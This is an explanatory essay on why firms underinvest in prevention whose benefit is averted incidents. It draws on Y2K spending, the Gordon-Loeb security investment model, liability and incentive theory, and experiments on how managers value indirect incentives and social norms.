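# Why organisations underinvest in work whose payoff is averted future incidents

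## What is an averted incident, and why is its value hard to see?

Some work pays off only because something bad does not happen. Maintenance is the familiar example, but security, accident prevention and much of the safety work at artificial intelligence companies also fit this description. Management researchers have long asked whether organisations spend too little on such work. Suppose a plant manager has $400,000 left in the budget and must choose between two proposals. New motors would cut the electricity bill by $450,000 a year. New relief valves would halve the annual risk of an explosion, from 2% to 1%, and an explosion would cost the firm $50 million.

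The usual way to compare the two is to work out the expected loss, which is the probability of an incident multiplied by its cost. Without the valves the firm's expected loss is $1 million a year, and with them it is $500,000. So the valves are worth $500,000 a year to the firm, slightly more than the motors. (If an explosion would also injure the neighbours, society's expected loss is larger than the firm's, and the valves are worth more to society than to the firm.)

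The motors still have an advantage that this sum leaves out. Their saving is a direct benefit, meaning a gain in the measure on which the firm judges the manager, here the plant's costs this year. The valves bring an indirect benefit, which reaches the manager or the firm only through a further step, such as a later cost avoided. In this year's accounts they appear as $400,000 spent. The valves are an example of prevention, which is work done before an incident to make it less likely or less harmful. When prevention works, the result is an averted incident, meaning a harmful event that would have happened, or would have been more likely or worse, without that work. The manager will see the saving from the motors but probably never see the gain from the valves. Even so, picking the motors is not necessarily a mistake. That depends on what the next dollar of prevention would avert and on whose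 losses count.

### The counterfactual problem

The benefit of prevention is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody observes what would have happened, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody sees the electricity bill that the old motors would have run up this year either, but last year's bill is a good estimate of it. Last year's accident record is a very poor estimate of the accidents the plant would have had without new valves, because most years have no accidents with or without them.

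Five years without an explosion are poor evidence of whether the plant's valves work. If each year's risk is independent, the chance of five such years is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, without the valves and 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, with them, so the manager should expect no explosion either way. After those five years, someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the valves halve the risk or do nothing should put the odds at about 51 to 49 in favour of the valves halving it.

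Suppose a hundred such plants all buy the valves. Over five years, about ninety would have had no explosion anyway, about five have one despite the valves, and in the remaining five or so the valves avert one. Managers at the ninety-five plants without an explosion cannot tell whether the valves averted one at theirs. The only managers who see an explosion are those at the five plants where the valves did not prevent it. Seeing one should lower a manager's confidence in the valves from 50% to about 34%, even if the valves work as advertised.

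Pooling many firms solves the problem in principle. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power) and will accept a 5% chance of seeing one where none exists (the 5% level). The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of observations needed in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

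To test whether valves prevent explosions, a researcher would need to watch some 460 plants with the valves and another 460 without them for five years, and would then compare about 23 explosions with about 46. Few firms own that many plants, and studying rarer accidents would take far more. A firm can instead count something more common, such as small leaks, but then someone has to show that fewer leaks mean fewer explosions.

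Because managers learn so little from outcomes, they rely more on other guides, such as social norms, which are shared beliefs about what people in a group do or approve of. A manager's belief that most plant managers in the company buy such valves is a descriptive norm, while the belief that colleagues approve of those who buy them is an injunctive norm. The two can conflict, for example when managers all praise prevention but none of them fund it.

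### The preparedness paradox

The same gap in the evidence misleads people who look back on a danger. When good preparation keeps the damage small, the danger looks minor, and the warning that prompted the preparation can look like a false alarm. This is called the preparedness paradox.

The paradox describes a mistake people make when preparation worked, so citing it can't establish that the preparation did work, though people sometimes use it that way. When the danger was small all along, it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and take the lack of incidents as proof that preparation succeeded. Since nothing goes wrong in either case, telling them apart requires evidence about what happened where people did not prepare, or about what people found when they looked for faults.

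### The year 2000 computer problem

Both kinds of evidence exist for the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, and analysts still disagree about it. Programmers in the early decades of computing saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits. Such a program would read the year 00 as 1900 and go wrong whenever it sorted dates, compared them or counted the days between them. In the lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017), a software engineer who had led the consultancy Deloitte's Y2K services, reports that one insurer sent out renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. Unlike ordinary software errors, this fault could strike a great many systems at once.

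Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), repeated a Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for the United States, of which the federal government spent more than $8 billion. It also cited estimates of $134 billion for the United States and $320 billion worldwide from the market research firm International Data Corporation, and a journalist's figure of $500 billion worldwide. Thomas regards the global estimates as poorly evidenced.

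After the date passed, the Senate committee counted hundreds of faults, including late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies and a degraded spy satellite system, but no serious disruption anywhere. Repairs caused some of the trouble. Thomas reports that the Pentagon lost its satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a botched fix.

The most serious harm on record took place in a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, where software miscalculated mothers' ages from 4 January to 24 May 2000 before a routine audit caught the fault. The hospital wrongly told 150 pregnant women that they were at low risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Four of them gave birth to babies with the condition and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. Staff had noticed odd results but attributed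 them to a different mix of women. The official inquiry partly blamed overconfidence resulting from the service's earlier success.

The Senate committee called the Y2K expenditure necessary. The Australian economist Quiggin (2004) presents the best-argued opposing case in *The Y2K scare*, which holds that most of the money was wasted. Quiggin argues that organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke ("fix on failure") for most systems, and made advance repairs only to the few where a failure would be intolerable.

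Quiggin compares organisations and governments that prepared thoroughly with those that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italian organisations repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many of the 23 million small businesses in the United States had made no confirmed preparations. All of them fared about as well as the firms and governments that had checked everything. The year 1999 had also provided an early test, because the consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of Y2K failures would occur that year, as systems began to handle later dates. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999. Quiggin reasons that if none did, the best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was already zero.

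This is the right sort of evidence, since it is meant to supply the missing counterfactual, but the comparison group had received part of the treatment. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax, here comes a history lesson*, published in The Conversation, points out that software suppliers sent their corrections to all their customers, so the work of those who prepared also protected those who did not. Late starters also paid less for repairs. Fixing business software cost one or two dollars per line of code in 1996, and by Thomas's account automated tools eventually cut that to a few pennies. The Senate committee added that it had probably underestimated how much repair other countries did in the last two months of 1999, and that many of them had kept extra staff on standby or switched to manual operation.

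Quiggin replies that if countries could free-ride on American repairs, Australia could have done so too, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. Quiggin also argues that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices that each needed checking, other people's work should not have helped Italy much. The second argument is a good one against the more alarming forecasts. The first works as advice to a single country but not to all of them at once, because somebody had to write the corrections that the others used.

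Italy also spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999 alone, according to IDC figures that Thomas quotes. Per telephone line, a rough proxy for how computerised a country was, that comes to $97, against $195 in the United States. The comparison is therefore between half the American level of spending and all of it. It gives fairly good grounds for thinking that the last part of the American money bought little, but it doesn't show what the first part bought. IDC itself reached a similar conclusion, estimating that the United States had overspent by up to $41 billion, a little under a third of its figure for the American total. In Computerworld's *Execs back Y2K spending all the way*, a dozen board-level executives and technology professionals firmly denied having overspent, but they had approved or managed the spending and so had an interest in defending it.

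The other kind of evidence comes from tests. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants forward to the last day of 1999, and the security system locked everyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear operator tried the same with its reactor's computers, and they shut the reactor down. Thomas gives many such cases, which show that the fault was real. They are weaker evidence of its scale, because they come from a list of failures, and nobody lists the tests in which nothing happened. One example does include the full count. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates and about 4% of those had a problem, which makes three or four faulty controllers. Even that many mattered, because Kraft would have had to stop any production line it could not monitor. Across industry, the early forecasts were far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999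 analysts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips (those built into equipment such as lifts and pumps) to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, tests suggested a rate of 0.001%.

Even the record of what happened is incomplete. Companies had no reason to announce faults they had quietly fixed, and the Senate committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. In surveys taken before the date change, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K faults, and the public knew almost nothing about them. This can support either side, because it means that the problem was common but also that firms could usually fix faults after they occurred without anyone noticing.

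Sheffield is a difficult case for fix on failure, because the policy depends on people noticing failures, and the one there went unrecognised for more than four months. Quiggin would presumably include a screening laboratory among the critical systems that should be repaired in advance. But somebody has to go through the systems to decide which ones are critical, and a good part of the money went on that kind of checking.

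Y2K also shows that organisations do not always underinvest in prevention. Quiggin attributes the heavy spending to how managers would have been blamed. A manager who argued for waiting stood to gain modestly if nothing broke and risked a lawsuit if something did. A manager who checked everything could credit the checking if nothing broke. The hazard had a fixed date and a cause that a juror could understand, and few other preventable hazards have either.

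Quiggin and Thomas agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair. Thomas accepts that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat, and that some suppliers pushed customers into needless upgrades by refusing to certify equipment that had never contained a clock. They still disagree about how far down the list of less important systems the checking should have gone. A comparison of similar systems, some repaired in advance and others left until they failed, could have settled this at modest cost. In *Y2K*, a look back after twenty-five years, Quiggin finds almost no serious peer-reviewed research on what the alternatives would have cost or achieved, and hardly anyone who has changed their mind.

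## When is low spending on prevention a mistake?

Quiggin and Thomas disagree about where Y2K spending should have stopped, and the same question arises for any kind of prevention. The usual answer in economics is to stop when one more dollar would avert only one dollar of expected loss. An organisation underinvests if it stops before that point, so whether it has underinvested depends on whose losses are counted.

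Low spending on prevention is not a mistake if the next dollar would avert less than a dollar of losses, counting everyone's. It can be right for the firm but too low for society when part of the loss falls on other people. It can also be too low for the firm itself, when whoever sets the budget underestimates the loss or has no personal reason to care about it. These cases look alike from outside but need different remedies. For example, a firm that already estimates its own losses correctly will not change its budget if it gets better information about them.

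### The Gordon-Loeb model

The best-known model of where to stop comes from computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that is deciding how much to add to the protection of some data, such as a customer list. If the firm adds nothing, an attack succeeds with probability v. The potential loss L is the money a breach would cost multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks, so the expected loss is vL. Spending an amount z lowers the attack's chance of success from v to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to maximise

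[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

which is the expected loss averted minus the money spent. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero.

These conditions alone show only that the firm should spend less than its whole expected loss. To get a tighter result, Gordon and Loeb choose two classes of breach function:

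S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α (above zero) and β (at least 1) measure how productive the spending is. For both classes, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. This limit is easiest to derive for the second class, in which each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion. If k is that proportional rate and x is k times the expected loss, vL, then the best spending as a fraction of the expected loss is ln(x) ÷ x, which is never larger than 1/e. In the first class, the limit is 25% when β is 1 and approaches 37% as β grows.

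The 37% is a maximum, and the right budget can be far lower. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the model to an imaginary manufacturer's databases. A $100 million database with a 20% chance of a breach merits $4 million of protection, or 20% of its expected loss. Another of the same value with an 80% chance merits only $3 million, less than 4% of its expected loss, because the example assumes that the first few million dollars remove nearly all of the danger there. Gordon and Loeb also find cases where the most vulnerable data merit no spending. For instance, a company trying to sell a division may find that news of the sale can leak through so many people that no affordable monitoring would help.

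The ceiling also depends on assumptions that often fail. Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average outcome, and which decides once, for a single period. A later extension, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), drops the single period and lets attacks come in clusters. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the possible loss is not catastrophic, that the firm already has basic security in place, so new measures carry no fixed costs, and that attackers do not respond to what the firm does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) drops the last assumption by adding an attacker who weighs costs and gains. In that model, the defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss.

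Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every function that meets their conditions. Willemson shows that it doesn't in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, by building functions for which the best spending comes close to 50% of the expected loss. The construction starts from dangers that a known sum would remove completely. For example, if the expected loss is $10 million and spending z million dollars reduces it to 10 × (1 − z/10)² million, the best choice is to spend $5 million. Y2K was closer to this sort of danger, since a program with corrected dates has no date fault left. When Willemson relaxes a technical condition about the smoothness of the curve, the share can approach 100%. In response, *Investing in Cybersecurity* says that mathematicians have extended the 37% result to a large range of other functions. But Willemson points out that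 there is no reason to think any of the original functions describes a real system, so the 37% figure can't be used to judge an actual budget.

### One case in millions of dollars

The model is more useful for showing how different causes of low spending compare. Suppose a plant has a 10% chance each year of an accident that would cost $100 million, which makes an expected loss of $10 million. Spending z million dollars a year on prevention reduces the expected loss to 10 ÷ (1 + z). (This is Gordon and Loeb's first class with α and β both equal to 1.) The total cost to minimise is

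10 ÷ (1 + z) + z

The total is lowest when 10 ÷ (1 + z)² = 1, which gives z = √10 − 1, or 2.16. The remaining expected loss is 3.16 and the total is 5.32.

A firm that bears only 30% of the loss instead minimises 3 ÷ (1 + z) + z, and spends $0.73 million. A manager who perceives only half the loss, at a firm that bears all of it, minimises 5 ÷ (1 + z) + z, and spends $1.24 million. All columns in the table except the last are in millions of dollars.

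| What counts in the decision | Spending | Society's remaining expected loss | Society's total cost | Society's loss averted by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | 2.16 | 3.16 | 5.32 | $1.00 |
| Half, because the manager perceives only half | 1.24 | 4.47 | 5.71 | $2.00 |
| 30%, because others bear the rest | 0.73 | 5.77 | 6.51 | $3.33 |
| 15%, because the manager perceives half of a 30% share | 0.22 | 8.16 | 8.39 | $6.67 |

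The firm that bears 30% of the loss is not making a mistake from its own point of view, because the next dollar it spent on prevention would reduce its own expected loss by exactly one dollar. The manager who perceives half the loss does cost the firm money by spending 43% too little. The total cost is only 7% too high, though, because the last dollars before the best level of spending avert little more than they cost.

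The two shortfalls do much more damage together than separately. A manager who perceives only half the loss adds 0.38 to society's total, and a firm that bears only 30% of the loss adds 1.18, but a manager who perceives half of a 30% share adds 3.07. The same misjudgement therefore does the most harm to society in firms that bear little of the loss.

### Losses that fall on other people

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide. The Council of Economic Advisers warns in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may lead private firms into "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity, where they spend the right amount for themselves but too little for society. A firm that follows the 37% rule can still underinvest in this way. In the worked case, 37% of the firm's own $3 million share of the expected loss is $1.1 million,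 about half of what society's losses justify. Externalities can also lead to overspending, as when a burglar alarm only sends thieves next door and so is worth more to its owner than to the street as a whole.

One remedy is to make firms pay for the harm they do, but a firm cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that this limit weakens the incentive to take care, because someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Suppose the plant belongs to a company worth $30 million that is liable for all $100 million of damage from any accident. The company can lose only $30 million, so it spends $0.73 million on prevention, the same as if it were liable for 30% of the damage. A company worth $10 million or less would spend nothing. The same reasoning applies to any firm whose potential liability exceeds its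 assets, which may include some AI developers.

Limited assets also affect which risks a firm takes on. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Even if the utility runs the plant as carefully as possible, building it may have been a mistake.

Shavell finds the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm pays damages only if it took less than proper care. In the worked case, the company worth $30 million could spend the proper $2.16 million and owe nothing. If it spent only $0.73 million, its spending and expected liability would total $2.46 million, so it would choose proper care. Negligence is cheaper only for companies worth less than $25 million. This assumes that a court can determine the proper level of care, which is hard when accidents are rare.

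It also assumes that spending on care does not reduce what the company has left to pay victims. Shavell calls that effect unimportant, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that the ranking reverses when care costs money. Firms then take more care under strict liability, where they pay for any harm they cause.

Insurance may not close the gap either. If the party with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would go on losses it would never have had to pay. If the law makes insurance compulsory, firms will take proper care provided insurers can observe how careful they are and adjust premiums accordingly. But when insurers cannot see how well a utility trains its operators, for example, compulsory cover can leave the utility with less reason to train them than before.

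### Paying for what the firm can measure

A firm that bears the whole loss from an incident may still spend less on prevention than is in its own interest, because it acts through employees and can reward only what it can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort between something measurable, such as output, and something that isn't, such as looking after the machines. If an hour of either is equally tiring and the firm pays a bonus for output, the employee puts all their effort into output. Where the unmeasured work is essential, the firm does best to pay a fixed wage, even if the employee doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the firm asks.

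When the two tasks compete less directly, the best bonus rate for output is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is what another hour spent on output is worth to the firm, and B₂ is what another hour spent on care is worth. C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂, which comes from the employee's cost of effort, is the amount of care that each extra hour of output displaces. If an hour of output is worth $100, an hour of care is worth $150 and each hour of output displaces 0.8 hours of care, the net value of an extra hour of output is $100 − (0.8 × $150) = −$20, so a bonus for output would cost the firm more than it gained. A plant manager whose bonus is tied to this year's costs faces much the same trade-off when choosing between new motors and new relief valves.

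However, firms can anticipate this problem, and Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that firms respond to it. Managers of restaurants owned by fast-food chains typically get no incentive pay, while franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales. A firm can also assign production and maintenance to different people, so that nobody has to choose between them. The model therefore gives reason to expect neglect only where a firm ties pay strongly to output and leaves maintenance to the same people.

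### Why fear of loss does not fill the gap

Most people dislike large losses more than the averages would justify, but this risk aversion does not necessarily lead them to spend more on prevention. Ehrlich and Becker, whose 1972 article founded this line of research, distinguished self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes it less likely. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that more risk-averse people buy more self-insurance but not necessarily more self-protection. This result qualifies a footnote in which Gordon and Loeb write that a more risk-averse firm would spend more on security.

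The reason is visible in the standard model, as Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, sets it out. Someone with wealth w who spends e on prevention, and who might lose an amount ℓ, maximises

p(e) × u(w − e − ℓ) + (1 − p(e)) × u(w − e)

where p(e) is the probability of the loss and u measures how much the person values each level of wealth. The money spent is gone in both outcomes. If the accident happens anyway, the person is worse off than if they had bought no prevention, and a risk-averse person cares most about that outcome.

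Suppose an owner has $100 million, could lose $80 million of it, and can buy a measure that lowers the probability of the loss by 15 percentage points. A risk-neutral owner would pay up to $12 million, whatever the starting probability. A risk-averse owner whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common choice, would pay only about $6.4 million to lower the probability from 70% to 55%, because the loss is still likely to happen. The same owner would pay about $19 million to lower it from 16% to 1%. This fits a general pattern. Hofmann's *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving* reports that more risk-averse people choose more self-protection only if the probability of loss is small enough.

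Serious accidents are usually unlikely, so risk aversion should normally raise spending on preventing them. It won't have this effect if the manager underestimates the loss, and it does little to protect victims the firm will never have to compensate.

### If prevention paid, would firms already buy it?

The standard objection to claims of underinvestment is that firms want to make money, so they would buy any safety measure that was profitable. This objection doesn't apply to externalities or limited liability, where the measure doesn't pay for the firm. It is much stronger against the claim that firms neglect their own interests, particularly when accidents are frequent and cheap. For example, a factory that loses two days a month to the same broken conveyor has every chance to learn what maintenance is worth.

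The objection holds only if firms can find out that they are wrong, and when accidents are rare, neither experience nor competition helps much. In the worked case, a firm whose manager perceives half the loss saves $0.93 million a year compared with a firm that spends the right amount, but its annual chance of an accident is 4.5% instead of 3.2%. It has a 63% chance of going ten years without an accident. In any year without one, it looks like the better-run company, so investors who judge the two firms by their profits will usually favour the firm that spends too little.

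Safety professionals often answer the objection by arguing that managers overlook an accident's indirect costs, such as lost production, investigations and retraining. They say these are several times the direct costs, such as medical bills and compensation. (Avoiding either kind of cost is an indirect benefit in the sense used earlier.) Occupational Health & Safety's *When Safety Becomes Optional, Risk Becomes Inevitable* bases this claim on "research and professional experience" but cites no study.

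The most often quoted ratio of indirect to direct accident costs is four to one. It comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company and popularised it in a 1931 book on industrial accidents. Critics object that nobody can now check the records behind it, and that the ratio changes with the industry, the severity of the accident and what the analyst chooses to count.

The true ratio of indirect to direct costs matters a great deal. In the worked case, if the two are equal, a manager who counts only direct costs perceives half the loss, and the total cost is $5.71 million. If indirect costs are four times as large as direct ones, the manager perceives a fifth of the loss and spends $0.41 million, and the total rises to $7.49 million. But a manager who assumes a four-to-one ratio when the true ratio is one to one will believe the expected loss is $25 million and spend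 $4 million. The total is then $6.00 million, which is more than the $5.71 million that results from ignoring indirect costs. Anyone who wants to use a ratio should measure it at their own firm.

Even an accurate ratio gives only the size of the loss, and the decision also depends on how much of that loss the next dollar would avert. Studies of the return on safety programmes come closer to answering that. *The Economic Impact Of Workplace Safety Programs* (Khalighi, 2026) combines industry benchmarks with a case study and concludes that the benefits of such programmes consistently outweigh their costs. That is good evidence against having no programme, but weak evidence that firms with programmes should spend more, because the return on a whole programme is an average. At the best level of spending in the worked case, $2.16 million averts $6.84 million of expected loss, or more than three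 dollars for each dollar spent, but the firm has no reason to spend more because another dollar would avert no more than a dollar of loss.

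## How do managers value benefits that arrive indirectly, and what do social norms change?

The worked case assumed that the manager perceived only half of the loss. Management researchers have tested whether people really discount indirect benefits by offering them projects with known rewards and checking whether they value an indirect benefit less than a direct one. Most of these experiments concern environmental projects, not accidents. Environmental projects resemble prevention in that any gain to the firm comes less directly than it would from a cut in production costs. They differ in that people disagree about whether companies should spend money on the environment at all, whereas preventing explosions is an uncontroversial goal.

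### Equal pay for two projects

Merriman and Sen (2012), in *Incenting managers toward the triple bottom line*, studied how pay affects the environmental choices of middle managers; earlier research had focused on chief executives. (The triple bottom line is the idea that a firm should answer for its effects on people and the planet as well as its profit.) Participants chose how much to invest in an environmental sustainability project and in a project to cut production costs. Merriman and Sen varied how much each project would add to participants' pay, directly or indirectly. The sustainability project could raise pay indirectly because it also helped to lower costs.

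The results contradicted the predictions. When the incentives for the two projects were equal, participants invested significantly less in sustainability than in cost savings. They invested comparable amounts only when the sustainability incentive was larger. People who cared only about their pay would have been indifferent in the first case and preferred sustainability in the second, so something other than pay must have counted against the sustainability project.

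Merriman and Sen then drew two explanations from participants' written reasons. One is that participants undervalued the indirect incentive. In a hypothetical example, one project might pay a bonus of $1,000 directly, while another pays $500 directly and $500 through the costs it saves. Someone who treats an indirect dollar as worth 50 cents will value the second project at only $750. The firm would have to double the indirect part, raising the total to $1,500, for this person to find the two equally attractive.

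The other explanation is that participants had different social norms in mind when they made the decision. Someone might value both bonuses correctly and still feel that a manager's job is to cut costs. That person would also need extra pay to choose sustainability, so the investment figures alone cannot separate the two explanations. Participants' written reasons help, but people often give the reason that sounds best and may not know what influenced them.

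The difference matters for prevention. If participants simply undervalued indirect money, the finding should carry over to relief valves, whose benefit to a plant manager is just as indirect. If they were following a norm against environmental spending, it may not carry over at all. A further experiment could separate the two by offering a second cost-saving project that paid part of its bonus indirectly. A norm in favour of cutting costs would not count against that project, so any remaining shortfall would come from the indirect pay. (Even then, the shortfall would be a mistake only if the indirect money was as certain and as prompt as the direct money.)

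### The follow-up with 400 employees

Merriman and Sen returned to the question with two colleagues in *Increasing Employee Engagement in Organizational Sustainability Efforts* (Felo, Merriman and colleagues, 2014). They gave 400 American employees three performance objectives, two that would save the company money and one that would help the environment, and asked them to choose two. About a quarter of the employees worked in management, and three quarters had more than ten years' work experience.

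Each respondent read one of four versions of the scenario. In two versions the environmental objective also saved money, which indirectly raised the pay of respondents who chose it. The company's stated values emphasised either cost savings or sustainability. A hundred people read each version, and the table gives the number who included the environmental objective in their pair.

| | Company values emphasise cost savings | Company values emphasise sustainability |
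|---|---|---|
| Environmental objective also saves money | 74 | 68 |
| Environmental objective does not save money | 65 | 70 |

In the academic article on the experiment, Merriman, Sen and colleagues (2016), in *Employees and sustainability*, report that the preference for the environmental objective was significantly higher when it also brought financial benefits, but not when the company's values emphasised sustainability. The first claim fits the difference between 74 and 65, but the counts give it little support. The standard test for two proportions divides the difference by its standard error:

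z = (0.74 − 0.65) ÷ √(0.695 × 0.305 × 2 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.4

A result counts as significant at the usual 5% level when z is at least 1.96. With a z of 1.4, a gap this large in either direction would turn up by chance about 17% of the time if saving money made no difference. Counting only gaps in the predicted direction lowers that to about 8%. With the two columns combined, 142 of 200 people chose the environmental objective when it saved money and 135 of 200 when it did not, which gives a weaker z of about 0.8. A test of all four counts at once is not significant either (p ≈ 0.57).

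Felo and colleagues also call the difference significant but name no test. Adjusting for the respondents' ages and jobs might produce a stronger result, but in a randomised experiment, a result that appears only after adjustment deserves less confidence. If the true rates were 65% and 74%, the study would have needed about 400 people per version, instead of 100, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

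The comparison of 142 with 135 is the most useful for prevention because it shows what happened when the environmental objective brought extra indirect pay. The estimated effect is 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −5.5 to +12.5). That range is consistent with people ignoring the indirect pay or giving it some weight.

Felo and colleagues infer from the overall figure of 69% that naming and rewarding an environmental objective is enough to engage most employees. But people had to pick two objectives out of three, and two of the three possible pairs include the environmental one, so someone choosing a pair at random would include it 67% of the time. The respondents' written reasons show that many did not choose at random, but the 69% can't establish that they favoured the environment, because some may just have wanted one objective of each kind.

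The written reasons are more informative. One respondent noticed that the two cost-saving objectives paid less but chose them anyway because they would save the company the most, "although less bonus/incentive pay for me". This person had not overlooked the indirect incentive. Another imagined proposing to spend $100,000 to reduce the company's carbon footprint and wrote, "I'd be on the street corner selling apples." Both remarks fit the explanation that managers follow social norms better than the explanation that they undervalue indirect pay. However, Felo and colleagues printed only a few such comments, which they chose to illustrate strong preferences for financial goals.

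The respondents also rated how much the imaginary company cared about the environment and about profit. Their ratings for the environment varied roughly as intended, but their ratings for profit stayed high in all four versions, so a statement in favour of sustainability did not persuade them that the company would accept less profit to get it. Felo and colleagues call this a status quo bias. The respondents could also be right about how companies behave, since only 25% of them had employers who tied any rewards to sustainability. A plant manager who sees "safety first" on the wall but answers for this year's costs might well be right to conclude that the company would not accept less profit for more safety.

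### Deciding in dollars or in trees

Even if people assume that profit comes first, a firm might bring other norms to mind by changing how it presents a decision. Church, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *A Dollar for a Tree or a Tree for a Dollar?*, tested this by changing only the unit in which people stated their decision. Students played the manager of a division whose board had endorsed a tree-planting project as part of its corporate social responsibility, or work a company does for the good of society. Each could spend up to $1,000 of the division's money on trees costing $1 each. One group wrote down how many dollars to spend, and the other how many trees to plant.

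The choice involved small sums of real money. The researchers gave a tree-planting charity 1% of whatever a participant spent, and the participant kept 1% of whatever was left unspent, so planting all 1,000 trees cost a participant $10. Two weeks earlier, the students had rated how strongly they believed companies should sacrifice profit for social causes. Church and colleagues call this belief a personal norm, and left out the 20 of 90 students who chose the middle of the scale.

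They later gave a similar task to managers on an executive course in China, with an average of 14 years' work experience. The managers chose between 100,000 and 300,000 dollars or trees, and no real money depended on the answer. The table shows the average amounts.

| Participants | Decided in dollars | Decided in trees |
|---|---|---|
| Students who supported such spending | 545 | 713 |
| Students who did not | 501 | 474 |
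| Managers who supported such spending | 134,615 | 204,545 |
| Managers who did not | 123,600 | 139,556 |

Church and colleagues explain the pattern by what each unit brings to mind. Dollars lead participants to weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way, whereas trees draw their attention to what the money does for society, and so to the board's approval and their own view. Participants who support that social purpose then spend more, while the others are reminded that they don't think a company should have it.

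Two more groups of supporters helped to test this account. One decided in "within-company credits", each of which bought one tree, and spent 593 on average, about as much as those who decided in dollars. If thinking about money had been holding supporters back, they should have spent more when deciding in credits. The other group filled in both the dollars and the trees, and spent 711, so a firm would not have to hide the cost to get the effect.

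The groups were small, with 16 to 23 students in each and only 11 and 13 managers in the two supportive groups. Among supportive students, the difference between trees and dollars just reaches significance in a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.10. The evidence that the unit affects supporters more than others is weaker in the standard analysis (one-tailed p = 0.077), although a test that Church and colleagues weighted towards the pattern they expected gives 0.019. The managers' results point the same way, which makes the finding more believable.

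A safety department could try something similar by listing the number of workers that a set of relief valves would protect next to the valves' price. The comparison is imperfect because a thousand dollars buys a thousand trees that anyone can count, while the same money spent on valves only slightly lowers the probability of an accident. "Forty workers protected" also leaves out how much danger they were in. The two groups in the experiment had the same facts and incentives, so the result shows that the unit changed their decisions, but not whether the group that spent more decided better.

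### Why an appeal to costs can work better

In a field experiment at a large university, an appeal to costs worked better than an appeal to the environment. The university wanted staff to combine office supply orders so that each came to at least $50. This would save money and reduce pollution, so the university could honestly give either reason. In *True motives*, Amengual and Apfelbaum (2021) randomly assigned messages about limiting costs, limiting pollution or both, which employees saw whenever they opened the purchasing system. The researchers compared six months of orders with the six months before, covering 10,169 purchases by 556 offices.

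In Amengual and Apfelbaum's *Feel-Good Messaging Won't Always Motivate Your Employees*, the cost message led to significantly more combined orders than the pollution message. The researchers had expected the opposite, because in recent research social causes had inspired people to work harder. The effect of giving both reasons was less clear but tended to fall in between. In two follow-up experiments with imagined scenarios, people thought the cost message was closer to the organisation's real motive, and they were more willing to combine orders when the stated motive seemed genuine.

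This appears to conflict with the tree experiment, in which attention to the social purpose raised spending, but the two studies asked people to do different things. Spending their division's money on trees reduced the students' own pay, so thinking in dollars gave them no reason to plant any. Combining orders saved the university money, so the cost message gave its staff a reason to do it. Church and colleagues also separated supporters from everyone else, while the university's messages went to all employees, including those who didn't care about pollution or didn't believe the university did.

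This suggests giving managers a financial reason for prevention where there is one, for example that a failed pump stops production for two days. Where the losses fall on outsiders, a financial appeal would be false, and an appeal to the public good might meet the same disbelief as the pollution message. Amengual and Apfelbaum suspect that appeals to the public good can succeed in organisations that have consistently acted on the values they profess, even when it was expensive.

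### How pay can create a norm

In the experiments so far, people brought their norms with them, but a firm can also create norms through what it pays for. Fischer and Huddart (2008), in *Optimal Contracting with Endogenous Social Norms*, model employees who find an action easier to take the more their colleagues take it. The norm in their model is descriptive, meaning that it is the average level of the action among an employee's colleagues. It is "endogenous" because that average depends on the firm's incentives.

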